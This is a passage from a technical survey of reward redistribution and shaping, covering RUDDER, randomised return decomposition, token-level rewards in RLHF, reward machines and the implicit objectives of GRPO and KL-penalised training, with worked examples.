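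Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small tasks with long delays. In one, an agent on a 31 × 31 grid can defuse a bomb, which gives a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability 0.5, or collect small immediate rewards by running away. In another, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The best pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. Over 100 trials per setting, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

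The second task included potential-based shaping with three potentials. Shaping adds terms to the delayed reward but doesn't remove it, so the agent may still have to learn about the delay. A potential equal to the true value of each state would cancel the delay, as it did in the parcel task, so the size of RUDDER's advantage depends on the choice of potentials.

The results on 52 Atari games were less dramatic. RUDDER had higher average scores during training than the same PPO algorithm without redistribution on 32 games, and higher final scores on 29. Its advantage was clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where it moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the LSTM takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long episodes and may produce spurious rewards.

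### Randomised return decomposition

A simpler approach is to learn one reward r̂(s, a) for each state and action, and to choose these rewards so that their sum matches the score as closely as possible. The least-squares loss is

L = average over stored trajectories of [G(τ) − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)]².

Computing this loss requires every step of an episode, which takes a lot of computation when episodes are long. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) estimate the sum from a random sample of K of the T steps. They add up the rewards of the sampled steps, multiply by T/K and compare the result with the score.

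The estimate is right on average, but its random error adds a second term to the loss:

L + average of [T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))],

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within a trajectory. The second term penalises uneven rewards. This helps to choose between splits, since a single score of 10 fits rewards of 10 and 0 as well as it fits 5 and 5.

The penalty can also make the sum wrong even when an exact split exists. Suppose two equally common episodes have two steps each. Step x followed by y scores 10, and z followed by y scores 0. Rewarding x with 10 and the others with 0 fits both scores exactly. With K = 1, however, the loss is lowest when x gets 5, y gets 2.5 and z gets 0, so the two episodes total 7.5 and 2.5. In general, K = 1 gives each step the average score per step of the episodes that contain it, which is close to an earlier method called IRCR.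 With K = T, the penalty disappears. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the randomised method as a trade-off between the complexity of the decomposition and the accuracy of the estimate.

Unlike RUDDER, this method adds no final correction, so its step rewards sum only approximately to the trajectory's score. By the same reasoning as for small bonuses, if the learned sum is within δ of the score on every trajectory, a policy optimal under the learned reward is at most 2δ below the original optimum. But training minimises the average squared error on stored episodes, which doesn't limit the error on trajectories the agent hasn't tried.

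Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots from MuJoCo, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, K = 64 and 30 runs per task. It generally learned faster and ended with better policies than RUDDER, IRCR and two other methods. On most tasks, it also did better than a version without the variance penalty. In tests with K between 1 and 128, larger samples generally helped, but only one robot, HalfCheetah, clearly benefited from going beyond 64. The method also came first in three of four Atari games, with five runs per game, and lost to IRCR in the fourth, RoadRunner.

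The researchers computed the robots' scores by adding up ordinary step rewards, so the scores could be split exactly into step rewards. A score that isn't a sum would be a harder test. The agents also discounted the learned rewards with γ = 0.99, although the stated objective was the undiscounted score. A reward 300 steps away then counts for about 5% of its size, so even a perfect split wouldn't have guaranteed the same optimal policies.

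Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, prove a guarantee for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They also fit step rewards by least squares, and then lower the estimated value of actions about which the data say little. When rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most proportional to

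d · H³ / √N,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode and N is the number of recorded episodes. If episodes become twice as long, the designer needs 64 times as many of them to keep the same bound. The proof assumes that the average score of a trajectory really is a sum of step rewards.

RUDDER and the randomised method keep changing how they split the score while the agent learns from the resulting rewards. The agent's estimates may therefore never settle, as with changing potentials. Bahrpeyma writes in the 2026 survey that the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains is unresolved.

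### Dividing a language model's score among its tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model, which has learned to predict people's preferences, usually gives one score to a finished answer. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide this score among the answer's tokens without training another network. The reward model already computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each token when it produces the score. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the last layer and rescale them to add up to 1 over the answer. If the score is r and token t has weight αₜ, the token receives

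β · αₜ · r,

and the last token receives an additional (1 − β) · r. The setting β, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the score to spread. Apart from rounding, the total is exactly r for any β:

β · r · (α₁ + α₂ + …) + (1 − β) · r = r.

Nothing new is learned at this stage, so there is no redistribution loss.

Chan and colleagues claim that their method preserves the optimal policy because it is a form of potential-based shaping. In their proof, the potential of an unfinished answer is the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far. But both the score and the weights depend on how the model finishes the answer, so the potential isn't a function of the current state. It also equals the final score at the end of the answer, where the invariance theorem requires it to be 0.

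The conclusion still holds for the expected return because the parts add up to the score. This argument also covers β = 1, which Chan and colleagues exclude from their proof but use successfully in experiments. They also give a version that adds the token rewards to the full score, for a total of 2r. Doubling every score preserves the optimal policies as long as the score is the only objective. If training also includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, doubling the score makes that penalty relatively weaker. Chan and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by keeping the total constant.

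However, the split uses hindsight because its weights come from the finished answer. A later token can therefore change an earlier token's reward, as in the example with the endings X and Y. Chan and colleagues train with PPO, which credits each token only with the rewards from that point onwards. So even when the token rewards add up exactly to the trajectory's score, PPO's updates aren't guaranteed to favour the better answer.

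In practice, the method raised the average reward during training on all three tasks tested:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In ten runs on film reviews with the small model GPT-2, training with attention shares reached the best level of ordinary training in less than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. In dialogue, equal shares produced most of the gain, so much of the benefit there seems to come from spreading the score at all. Equal shares also kept training stable for film reviews of 140–160 tokens, where ordinary training often failed.

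An automated judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention shares to the one trained on the whole score 69.32% of the time, but it did not compare attention shares with equal shares. *RED* (2024) later divided a reward model's score among tokens in a different way and reported consistent improvements over training on the whole score, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

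Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. If an answer with a positive score contains a good argument and an insult, and the reward model attends to both, the insult also receives a positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that faster optimisation could make a model exploit flaws in the reward model sooner, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

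### A score that no sum can match

Suppose a robot gets a score of 1 if it visits both A and B in an episode, and 0 otherwise. It can visit each place at most once, and a designer wants to replace the score with a reward for each place plus a constant for starting the episode. Whatever the rewards are, the totals must satisfy

total for both + total for neither = total for A alone + total for B alone,

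because each side contains one reward for A, one for B and two constants. The true scores give 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so no choice of rewards can match them.

If the four cases are equally common in the data, the least-squares fit is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.25 for starting:

| Places visited | True score | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |
| A alone | 0 | 0.25 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.25 |
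| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |

Suppose the robot can choose between a sure visit to A alone and a risky route that visits both places with probability 0.2 and neither with probability 0.8. Under the fitted rewards, the sure visit is worth 0.25 and the risky route is worth 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.05. The robot therefore chooses the sure visit, even though its true value is 0 and the risky route's is 0.2, and more data with the same proportions wouldn't change that choice.

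The fit would be harmless here if outcomes were certain. It ranks visiting both places highest, so a robot that could reliably visit both would do so. The fit can lead to a wrong choice only when the robot has to choose between lotteries, as with the curved transformations of the return.

A small change to the score makes the fit useless even without randomness. Suppose the robot gets 1 for visiting exactly one of the two places and 0 for visiting both or neither. If the four cases are equally common, the least-squares fit gives every trajectory a total of 0.5, so the robot has no reason to prefer a trajectory that scores 1 to one that scores 0.

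RUDDER can handle both scores because its rewards may depend on the history. Under the first score, a robot that passes A and then B, visiting each with probability 0.5, starts with an expected score of 0.25. This rises to 0.5 if the robot visits A, and then to 1 if it also visits B. Visiting B earns 0.5 after a visit to A and 0 otherwise, so the total is always correct. An agent that can't remember whether it visited A can't tell why the reward for B changes.

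### Tasks that step rewards cannot express

Abel and colleagues asked more generally which tasks a designer can express with rewards that depend only on the current step. They considered three ways to describe a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared;
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs uncompared.

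For each kind, they prove that there are environments and tasks that no step reward can express. Their proof for trajectories uses two states in a row with two actions in each. Suppose a robot passes two gates and can go left or right at each. The designer wants it to go left once and right once, in either order. Write l₁ and r₁ for the rewards for going left and right at the first gate, and l₂ and r₂ for those at the second. Then

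(l₁ + γr₂) + (r₁ + γl₂) = (l₁ + γl₂) + (r₁ + γr₂).

The two good trajectories have the same combined return as the two bad ones, so they can't both have higher returns than both bad ones. This is true for any discount factor. It is a stronger result than showing that the scores can't be split exactly over the steps, because it means step rewards can't even reproduce the ranking.

A similar problem arises if the designer wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction, no matter which. There are four acceptable policies, but any step reward that makes all four optimal also makes mixing their actions optimal. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some step reward exactly when each state has its own list of allowed actions and the set contains every policy that stays within those lists. For the same reason, no step reward can make playing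 rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

Some of these tasks become possible if acceptable policies only have to be better than the rest and need not be equally good. For example, suppose the designer accepts any behaviour at the two gates except going right twice. Making the three acceptable policies equally good would make going right twice equally good too. But without discounting, a reward of 1 for each left turn gives the acceptable policies returns of 2, 1 and 1, while going right twice returns 0.

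In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, a designer can check whether any reward function expresses a given task. Abel and colleagues treat the reward for each state and action as an unknown and write each comparison the task requires as a linear inequality. Linear programming then finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist, in polynomial time. The check becomes NP-hard if rewards are limited to a fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1. Two environments may also each have a suitable reward for the same task even though no single reward works in both.

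To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the 200 sampled tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

One possible fix is to use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can characterise any set of deterministic policies. However, standard learning algorithms take a single number as the reward, and the paper leaves open how to check its conditions for more limited sets of rewards.

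### Adding memory to the state

The more common fix is to add to the state whatever part of the history affects the score. In the first task with A and B, two bits are enough, one for each place. The designer can then give a reward of 1 when the second bit switches on and 0 at every other step. The total reward always equals the score, so the risky route is worth 0.2 and the sure visit to A is worth 0.

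Reward machines do this systematically. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. It has a finite set of memory states, and a detector signals relevant events, such as a visit to A. One rule determines how each event changes the memory state, and another determines which reward function applies in each memory state.

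The main example is an office robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to a second state when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office in the second state earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on a decoration in either state ends it with no reward. The reward for reaching the office therefore depends on whether the robot has picked up coffee, even though its location is the same.

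For the task with A and B, the machine needs four memory states:

| Memory state | If the robot visits A | If the robot visits B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Move to "A only", reward 0 | Move to "B only", reward 0 |
| A only | Stay, reward 0 | Move to "both", reward 1 |
| B only | Move to "both", reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Both (final) | – | – |

The agent also needs access to the memory state. Suppose the robot starts halfway between A and B. If its policy depends only on its position and always sends it left from the middle, it will reach A, return to the middle and go left again. With access to the memory state, it can go left at first and right after visiting A.

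Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an environment with a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are pairs of an environment state and a memory state. Any policy has the same expected return in both. Standard algorithms and their guarantees therefore apply, but the agent has more states to learn about. On a grid of 100 squares, the task with A and B has 300 of these pairs before the episode ends. If the robot has to visit ten places in any order, the memory state must record which ones it has visited, and the number of pairs rises to about 102,000. If the order is fixed, the memory state only has to record how many it has visited, and there are 1,000 pairs.

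Knowing the machine's rules can partly offset this drawback. Once the robot has moved from one square to another, a program can work out what the machine would have done in every other memory state. So one real step gives a training example for each memory state, if the algorithm can learn from actions chosen by another policy. The designer still has to know which events matter and build a reliable detector for them, or learn the machine from data.

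A finite machine also can't represent every score, such as one that requires counting visits without an upper limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) develops a variant of reward machines for tasks that need counting. If every episode has at most T steps, an ordinary machine can count up to T, but it needs a separate memory state for each number.

A language model that writes a single answer needs no added memory, because its state already contains the whole text so far. But this creates so many possible states that the model must rely on what it has learned from similar texts. Chan and colleagues put the number at 50,257⁵¹² for GPT-2 with a context of 512 tokens.

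## Scoring a language model's answers against each other

Developers often train a language model by sampling several answers to the same prompt and rewarding each one according to how it compares with the others. The reward for an answer depends on the policy that generated the other answers, so it is not a fixed function of the trajectory. The ranking theorem and the results on transformed returns assume a fixed function, so they don't show whether this method preserves the optimal policies.

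### Answers as trajectories

When a language model writes a single answer, the prompt x is the start state, each token is an action and transitions are deterministic. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete. A checker then gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, for example by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the model's code on tests.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One can therefore treat the whole answer y as a single action, as Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out. The model's success probability on a prompt is

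p(x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over the right answers y.

The original objective J is the average of p(x) over the prompts.

### Group normalisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G. Answer i gets the score

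Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which avoids the extra computation of a second network.

If a fraction p of the answers is right, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The scores are therefore

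- (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer;
- −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong answer.

When two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When six are right, each right answer scores 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Mroueh (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly penalises rare failures.

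If the reward for a right answer is c instead of 1, the mean becomes cp and the standard deviation c√(p(1 − p)), so c cancels and the scores stay the same. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Video-ToC*, had to work around this when they trained a model to answer questions about videos. They wanted to give larger rewards on questions that require reasoning, so they set the reward for a right answer to e^(−α/M), where α is the number of right answers in M attempts without reasoning. The reward ranges from 0.37 for the easiest questions to 1 for the hardest, but GRPO removes the difference. They therefore multiplied the scores by e^(−α/M) after normalisation, which gives hard questions more weight without changing which answers are best.

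Rewards can take more than two values, for instance when a judge also ranks the right answers by quality, as in Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), *Prioritizing the Best*. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive constant, still doesn't change the scores, but other transformations generally do. The exception is a group of two answers, where Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the better one scores 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the difference in reward.

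With groups of two, training can favour the answer with the lower average reward if rewards are random. Suppose every rater gives answer X a 9, while 60% of raters give answer Y a 10 and the rest give it a 0. Y averages 6, but it beats X in 60% of pairs. Its average score against X is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training favours Y. As the group grows, an answer's average score approaches its average reward minus the overall mean, divided by the overall standard deviation, so X scores higher.

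### The objective behind the scores

Subtracting the group's mean does not by itself change the direction of the expected gradient. The gradient of p, written ∇p, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise p fastest. Zhou and colleagues explain that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The group's mean does depend slightly on the answer, because it includes the answer's own reward, but Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, note that this only multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G.

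Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. In a large group, the expected update for a prompt is

average of [A · ∇log π(y | x)] = average of [(r − p) · ∇log π(y | x)] / √(p(1 − p)).

The average of ∇log π(y | x) is 0, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1. The average of r · ∇log π(y | x) is ∇p. The update is therefore

∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also derives. This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO in effect maximises the average of that function over prompts.

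Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms have this form. Each one maximises

J_h = average over prompts of h(p(x)),

where h is an increasing function that depends on how the algorithm weights the answers. For rejection sampling, in which the model imitates only its right answers and skips prompts where it has none, h is close to log p. It gets closer as the number of answers per prompt grows. If the model keeps sampling each prompt until it has a fixed number of right answers, h is exactly log p.

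The slope of h is the weight that a prompt gets in training:

| Method | Slope of h | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain success rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large group | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 answers | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶)/p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives as much weight to a prompt that the model almost always gets right as to one that it almost always gets wrong.

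A right-or-wrong reward has only two values, so transforming it directly would preserve the optimal policies. This two-outcome exception doesn't cover J_h, because h transforms each prompt's success probability, which is an average over many answers, and J_h then averages the results over prompts.

### Trade-offs between prompts

With a single prompt, every increasing h has the same optimum, because raising h(p) means raising p. Davis and Recht add that the choice of h also doesn't matter if one model can be perfect on every prompt. Such a model has p(x) = 1 for every prompt x, which maximises every increasing h.

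If no model can be perfect on every prompt, h determines which prompts to sacrifice. Suppose training can produce either of two models, and there are two equally common prompts:

| Success rates on the two prompts | Average p | Average 2 arcsin √p | Average log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | **0.750** | 2.09 | **−0.29** |
| 1.0 and 0.48 | 0.740 | **2.34** | −0.37 |

Bold figures mark the preferred model. The first model has the higher average success rate, but the arcsine objective ranks the second higher. The objective's slope is steep near 1, so a rise from 0.75 to 1 adds 1.05, while a drop from 0.75 to 0.48 subtracts only 0.56.

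With a different pair of models, the logarithm is the one that departs from the average:

| Success rates on the two prompts | Average p | Average 2 arcsin √p | Average log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.57 | **−0.69** |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | **0.550** | **1.71** | −0.86 |

The logarithm penalises the drop from 0.5 to 0.2 by 0.92 and credits the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 with only 0.59.

These mistakes lower average success by 1 and 5 percentage points, but the logarithm can reduce it far more. It ranks a model with success rates of 0.1 and 0.02 above one with 1 and 0.001, although their averages are 0.06 and 0.5005. Rejection sampling with 16 answers per prompt would rank these two models correctly. Its version of h is bounded, and its totals for them are 1.45 and 3.40.

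Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the plain success rate, and expect the best choice to depend on the task. If the developer cares about average success on the training prompts, Davis and Recht are right about the optimum. But h also affects how quickly the model learns, and the evidence on learning speed favours the logarithm.

### Learning from rare successes

Tajwar and colleagues, in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), train on an approximation of log p by dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k answers is right. Up to a constant, log p is the sum

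pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + …

With N answers per prompt, averaging over the correct ones gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first N terms. Extra answers make the estimate less noisy, as they do for the plain success rate, but they also bring the objective closer to log p. *RL2ML* (2026) builds other objectives between the plain success rate and log p, each with an estimator that matches it exactly.

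Tajwar and colleagues first trained a small model on a million mazes. With 4 answers per maze, their method beat one that maximises the plain success rate with 128 answers per maze. It needed 16 to beat GRPO with 128. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, their method matched or beat GRPO, and it lost little of the variety in answers that helps a model find a right one over many attempts. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

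In the maze experiment, the method trained to maximise the plain success rate ended with a lower success rate than the other method. It can't have reached its own optimum, so the comparison shows that the other method learned better, not that its objective was better.

Small groups are also more likely to contain only right answers or only wrong ones, in which case every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If each answer is right with probability p, this happens to a group of four with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴, which is 12.5% at p = 0.5. But if half the prompts have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.1, the rate is 66%, although the average success rate is still 0.5. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that variation between prompts always raises this rate. They measured 69% when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on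 school mathematics problems in groups of four.

The proposed remedy is a fixed score of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The expected update is then 2∇p, so the objective is again the plain success rate, and groups in which every answer is wrong still provide a signal. Over seven runs, this method reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for a standard group-mean method. A test of whether the gain carried over to harder problems was positive but too small to be conclusive.

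Larger groups reduce the problem but leave room for fewer prompts in a fixed budget of answers. For methods that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, Gong and colleagues give the group size that minimises the error of the gradient:

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁),

where c₁ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts and c₃ measures the extra noise from estimating the mean with few answers. If c₃ is 49 times c₁, the best size is 8. Zhou and colleagues had concluded that the best size depends only on the data and the model's architecture, so that developers needn't retune it for longer training. Gong and colleagues found that it can change during training, and models trained with a group size that adapts did better than those with a fixed one.

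### The optimum under a KL penalty

Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. With a KL penalty of strength β, the objective for one prompt is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the objective. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same number, C, for every answer:

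R(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] = C.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes the result as the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward.

Without the penalty, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal. Adding the penalty leaves only one optimal policy, which gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give, including wrong ones. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

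Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, illustrate the optimum with a political question that has two possible answers. The reference model gives a slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values them at 1 and 2, and β = 1. The first and last rows of the table are theirs:

| Training rewards (slanted, neutral) | Change | Probability of the neutral answer | Average value to the user |
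|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| 6 and 7 | Add 5 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| 2 and 4 | Double | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 0 and 3 | Widen the gap to 3 | 0.69 | 1.69 |

Adding 5 to both rewards multiplies both e^(R/β) terms by e^(5/β), which cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. Doubling the rewards squares each term, so the optimum changes. A positive affine transformation of the rewards preserves the optimal policies in every environment without a KL penalty, but it can change the optimum when there is one. To double the rewards and keep the same optimum, the designer would also have to double β.

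Solving the formula for the reward shows exactly what the designer can change:

R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

For a given β and reference model, two rewards have the same optimum only if they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding such an amount does not change the optimum. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the result to potential-based shaping of token rewards. If the potential Φ is 0 for finished answers and there is no discounting, the bonuses on any answer to prompt x add up to −Φ(x), which is the same for every answer to that prompt.

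The last row of the table is better for the user, because the average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69. But the KL divergence also rises, from 0.07 to 1.00, so the original penalised objective falls from 1.16 to 0.69. The designer may accept this if the penalty is only a safeguard against bad text, but the policy is worse if staying close to the reference model is part of the goal.

### Group normalisation with a KL penalty

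Rescaling the reward does not change GRPO's scores, even with a KL penalty, because GRPO normalises the rewards before applying the penalty. But the normalisation is itself a rescaling, and it moves the optimum. If p is the proportion of right answers, the scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is at least 2, while the original rewards differ by 1.

Mroueh works out the consequences when each round of training finds the optimum for the current scores. If p is the success probability before a round, the odds of a right answer after it are

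p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · e^(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))),

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 1 and a reference model that is right 10% of the time, the original reward has its optimum at a success rate of 23%. Under GRPO, the success rate goes to 76% in the first round, then 53%, and settles at about 45%. Mroueh proves that the rate at which the process settles is always higher than the reference model's.

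The analysis assumes the standard KL penalty, but GRPO's own penalty works differently. Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient is essentially that of a KL divergence with the two models swapped, which they suspect may be unintended. Under the swapped penalty, the optimum has the form

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (C − R(y)),

where the constant C again makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the political example with rewards of 1 and 2, the neutral answer gets a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.23. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that swapping the models in the penalty has the same effect on the optimum as replacing R with −β log(C − R). This function preserves the ranking of the answers but stretches the differences near the top.

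At common settings, these distinctions may matter little for right-or-wrong rewards. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of β = 0.04 in a popular training library and expect the reward to outweigh the penalty. At that value, with the standard penalty, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by e²⁵, about 70 billion. A gap of 0.04 multiplies them by only 2.7, so the penalty still matters when answers have similar rewards.

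### Transforming a learned reward

Developers may have little reason to trust the exact sizes of scores that a reward model has learned from human choices. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that any increasing transformation of the scores still steers the language model towards answers that people prefer, and asks which transformation works best. Under a KL penalty, each transformation leads to a different policy.

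The choice also matters when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one answer scores 2.2 for helpfulness and −2.2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 for both. Both raw totals are 0. If a score of R means the answer is good in that respect with probability 1/(1 + e^(−R)), the first answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second has 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives −2.41 for the first answer and −1.39 for the second. Adding the transformed rewards therefore favours an answer that is good in both respects, even though the transformation preserves the ranking under each reward alone.

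Wang and colleagues look for the best transformation directly. They limit training rewards to the range from 0 to B, because an unlimited reward could push the model so far from the reference that it exploits flaws in the reward model. They prove that, among rewards in that range, a threshold reward gives the highest average value to the user. Answers with a value above a cutoff m get B, and those below it get 0. The cutoff differs between prompts and equals the average value the resulting policy achieves.

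Suppose three answers have values of 0, 5 and 10 and reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If B is large enough to multiply an answer's weight by 10, rewarding only the best answer gives an average value of 6.05, and rewarding the best two gives 5.43. The cutoff is therefore 6.05, so the middle answer, with a value of 5, gets no reward. If B only doubles an answer's weight, the averages are 3.18 and 3.57, so rewarding the best two is better. In general, an answer should get the full reward if its value is higher than the policy's average without that reward.

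In practice, the program estimates the cutoff from a sample of the reference model's answers. Wang and colleagues found the exact cutoff too restrictive and used a relaxed version in their experiments. They steered models during writing instead of retraining them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the relaxed version won or tied more than 66% of comparisons against each alternative, averaged over the settings tested.

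## Bonuses for length, format and reasoning quality

A checker that grades only final answers gives the same reward to a clear proof and to ten pages of confused reasoning that end in the right number. Developers therefore often add terms to the correctness reward that favor brevity, following a format, or reasoning that another model rates highly. These terms depend on the whole answer, and unlike potential-based bonuses, they don't cancel at the end.

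### Multiplying correctness by a quality rating

In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate reasoning and used its ratings as a bonus. They call reasoning good if its overall structure and individual steps are both efficient and sound. For training data, they collected answers from seven open models and kept only the correct ones. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to identify which steps built on which and then to compare pairs of answers to the same question. They trained the rating model on 103,000 of these comparisons, and it matched the labels on 88.6% of pairs it hadn't seen. Human experts agreed with 90% of the labels in a sample of 400 pairs, excluding ties.

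Let q be the rating, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

- 1 − α + αq for a right answer;
- 0 for a wrong answer.

The weight α determines how much quality counts. At α = 0.2, a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1.

This reward can have a different set of optimal policies from correctness alone, although Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that the two sets are the same. If two right answers to one prompt have ratings of 0.9 and 0.2, they earn 0.98 and 0.84 at α = 0.2. Under the original reward, a policy could give either answer and be optimal, but after shaping only the first is optimal.

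The proof presents the bonus as potential-based shaping. The potential of an unfinished answer is its rating if the answer will turn out to be right, and 0 otherwise. This potential has the same two faults as Chan and colleagues' potential for token rewards: it depends on how the answer ends, and it isn't 0 when the answer is finished. Setting it to 0 for finished answers would cancel the bonuses, so training would no longer favor better reasoning.

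The reward does give one-way preservation. Every right answer earns more than every wrong one, so if a right answer to a prompt is available, a policy that is free to choose any answer and is optimal after shaping always answers correctly. If no right answer is available, every answer earns 0 both before and after shaping.

### When the model cannot always be right

Real models make mistakes because their abilities are limited, and a KL penalty also keeps some probability on wrong answers. If a policy is right with probability p and its right answers have an average rating of q̄, its expected reward is

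p · (1 − α + αq̄).

A less accurate policy can now come out ahead:

| Accuracy | Average rating of right answers | Reward at α = 0.2 | Reward at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | **0.756** | 0.540 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.686 | **0.665** |

At α = 0.5, training favours the policy that is wrong three times as often. The preference switches at α ≈ 0.31. So even one-way preservation can fail when all the available policies make mistakes.

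Shaping can reduce accuracy only by a limited amount. No policy's shaped reward is higher than its accuracy, and the most accurate policy has a shaped reward of at least 1 − α times its accuracy. The policy with the highest shaped reward must therefore have at least 1 − α times the best possible accuracy. If the best possible accuracy is 90%, this guarantees 72% at α = 0.2 and only 45% at α = 0.5.

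### What the quality bonus did in training

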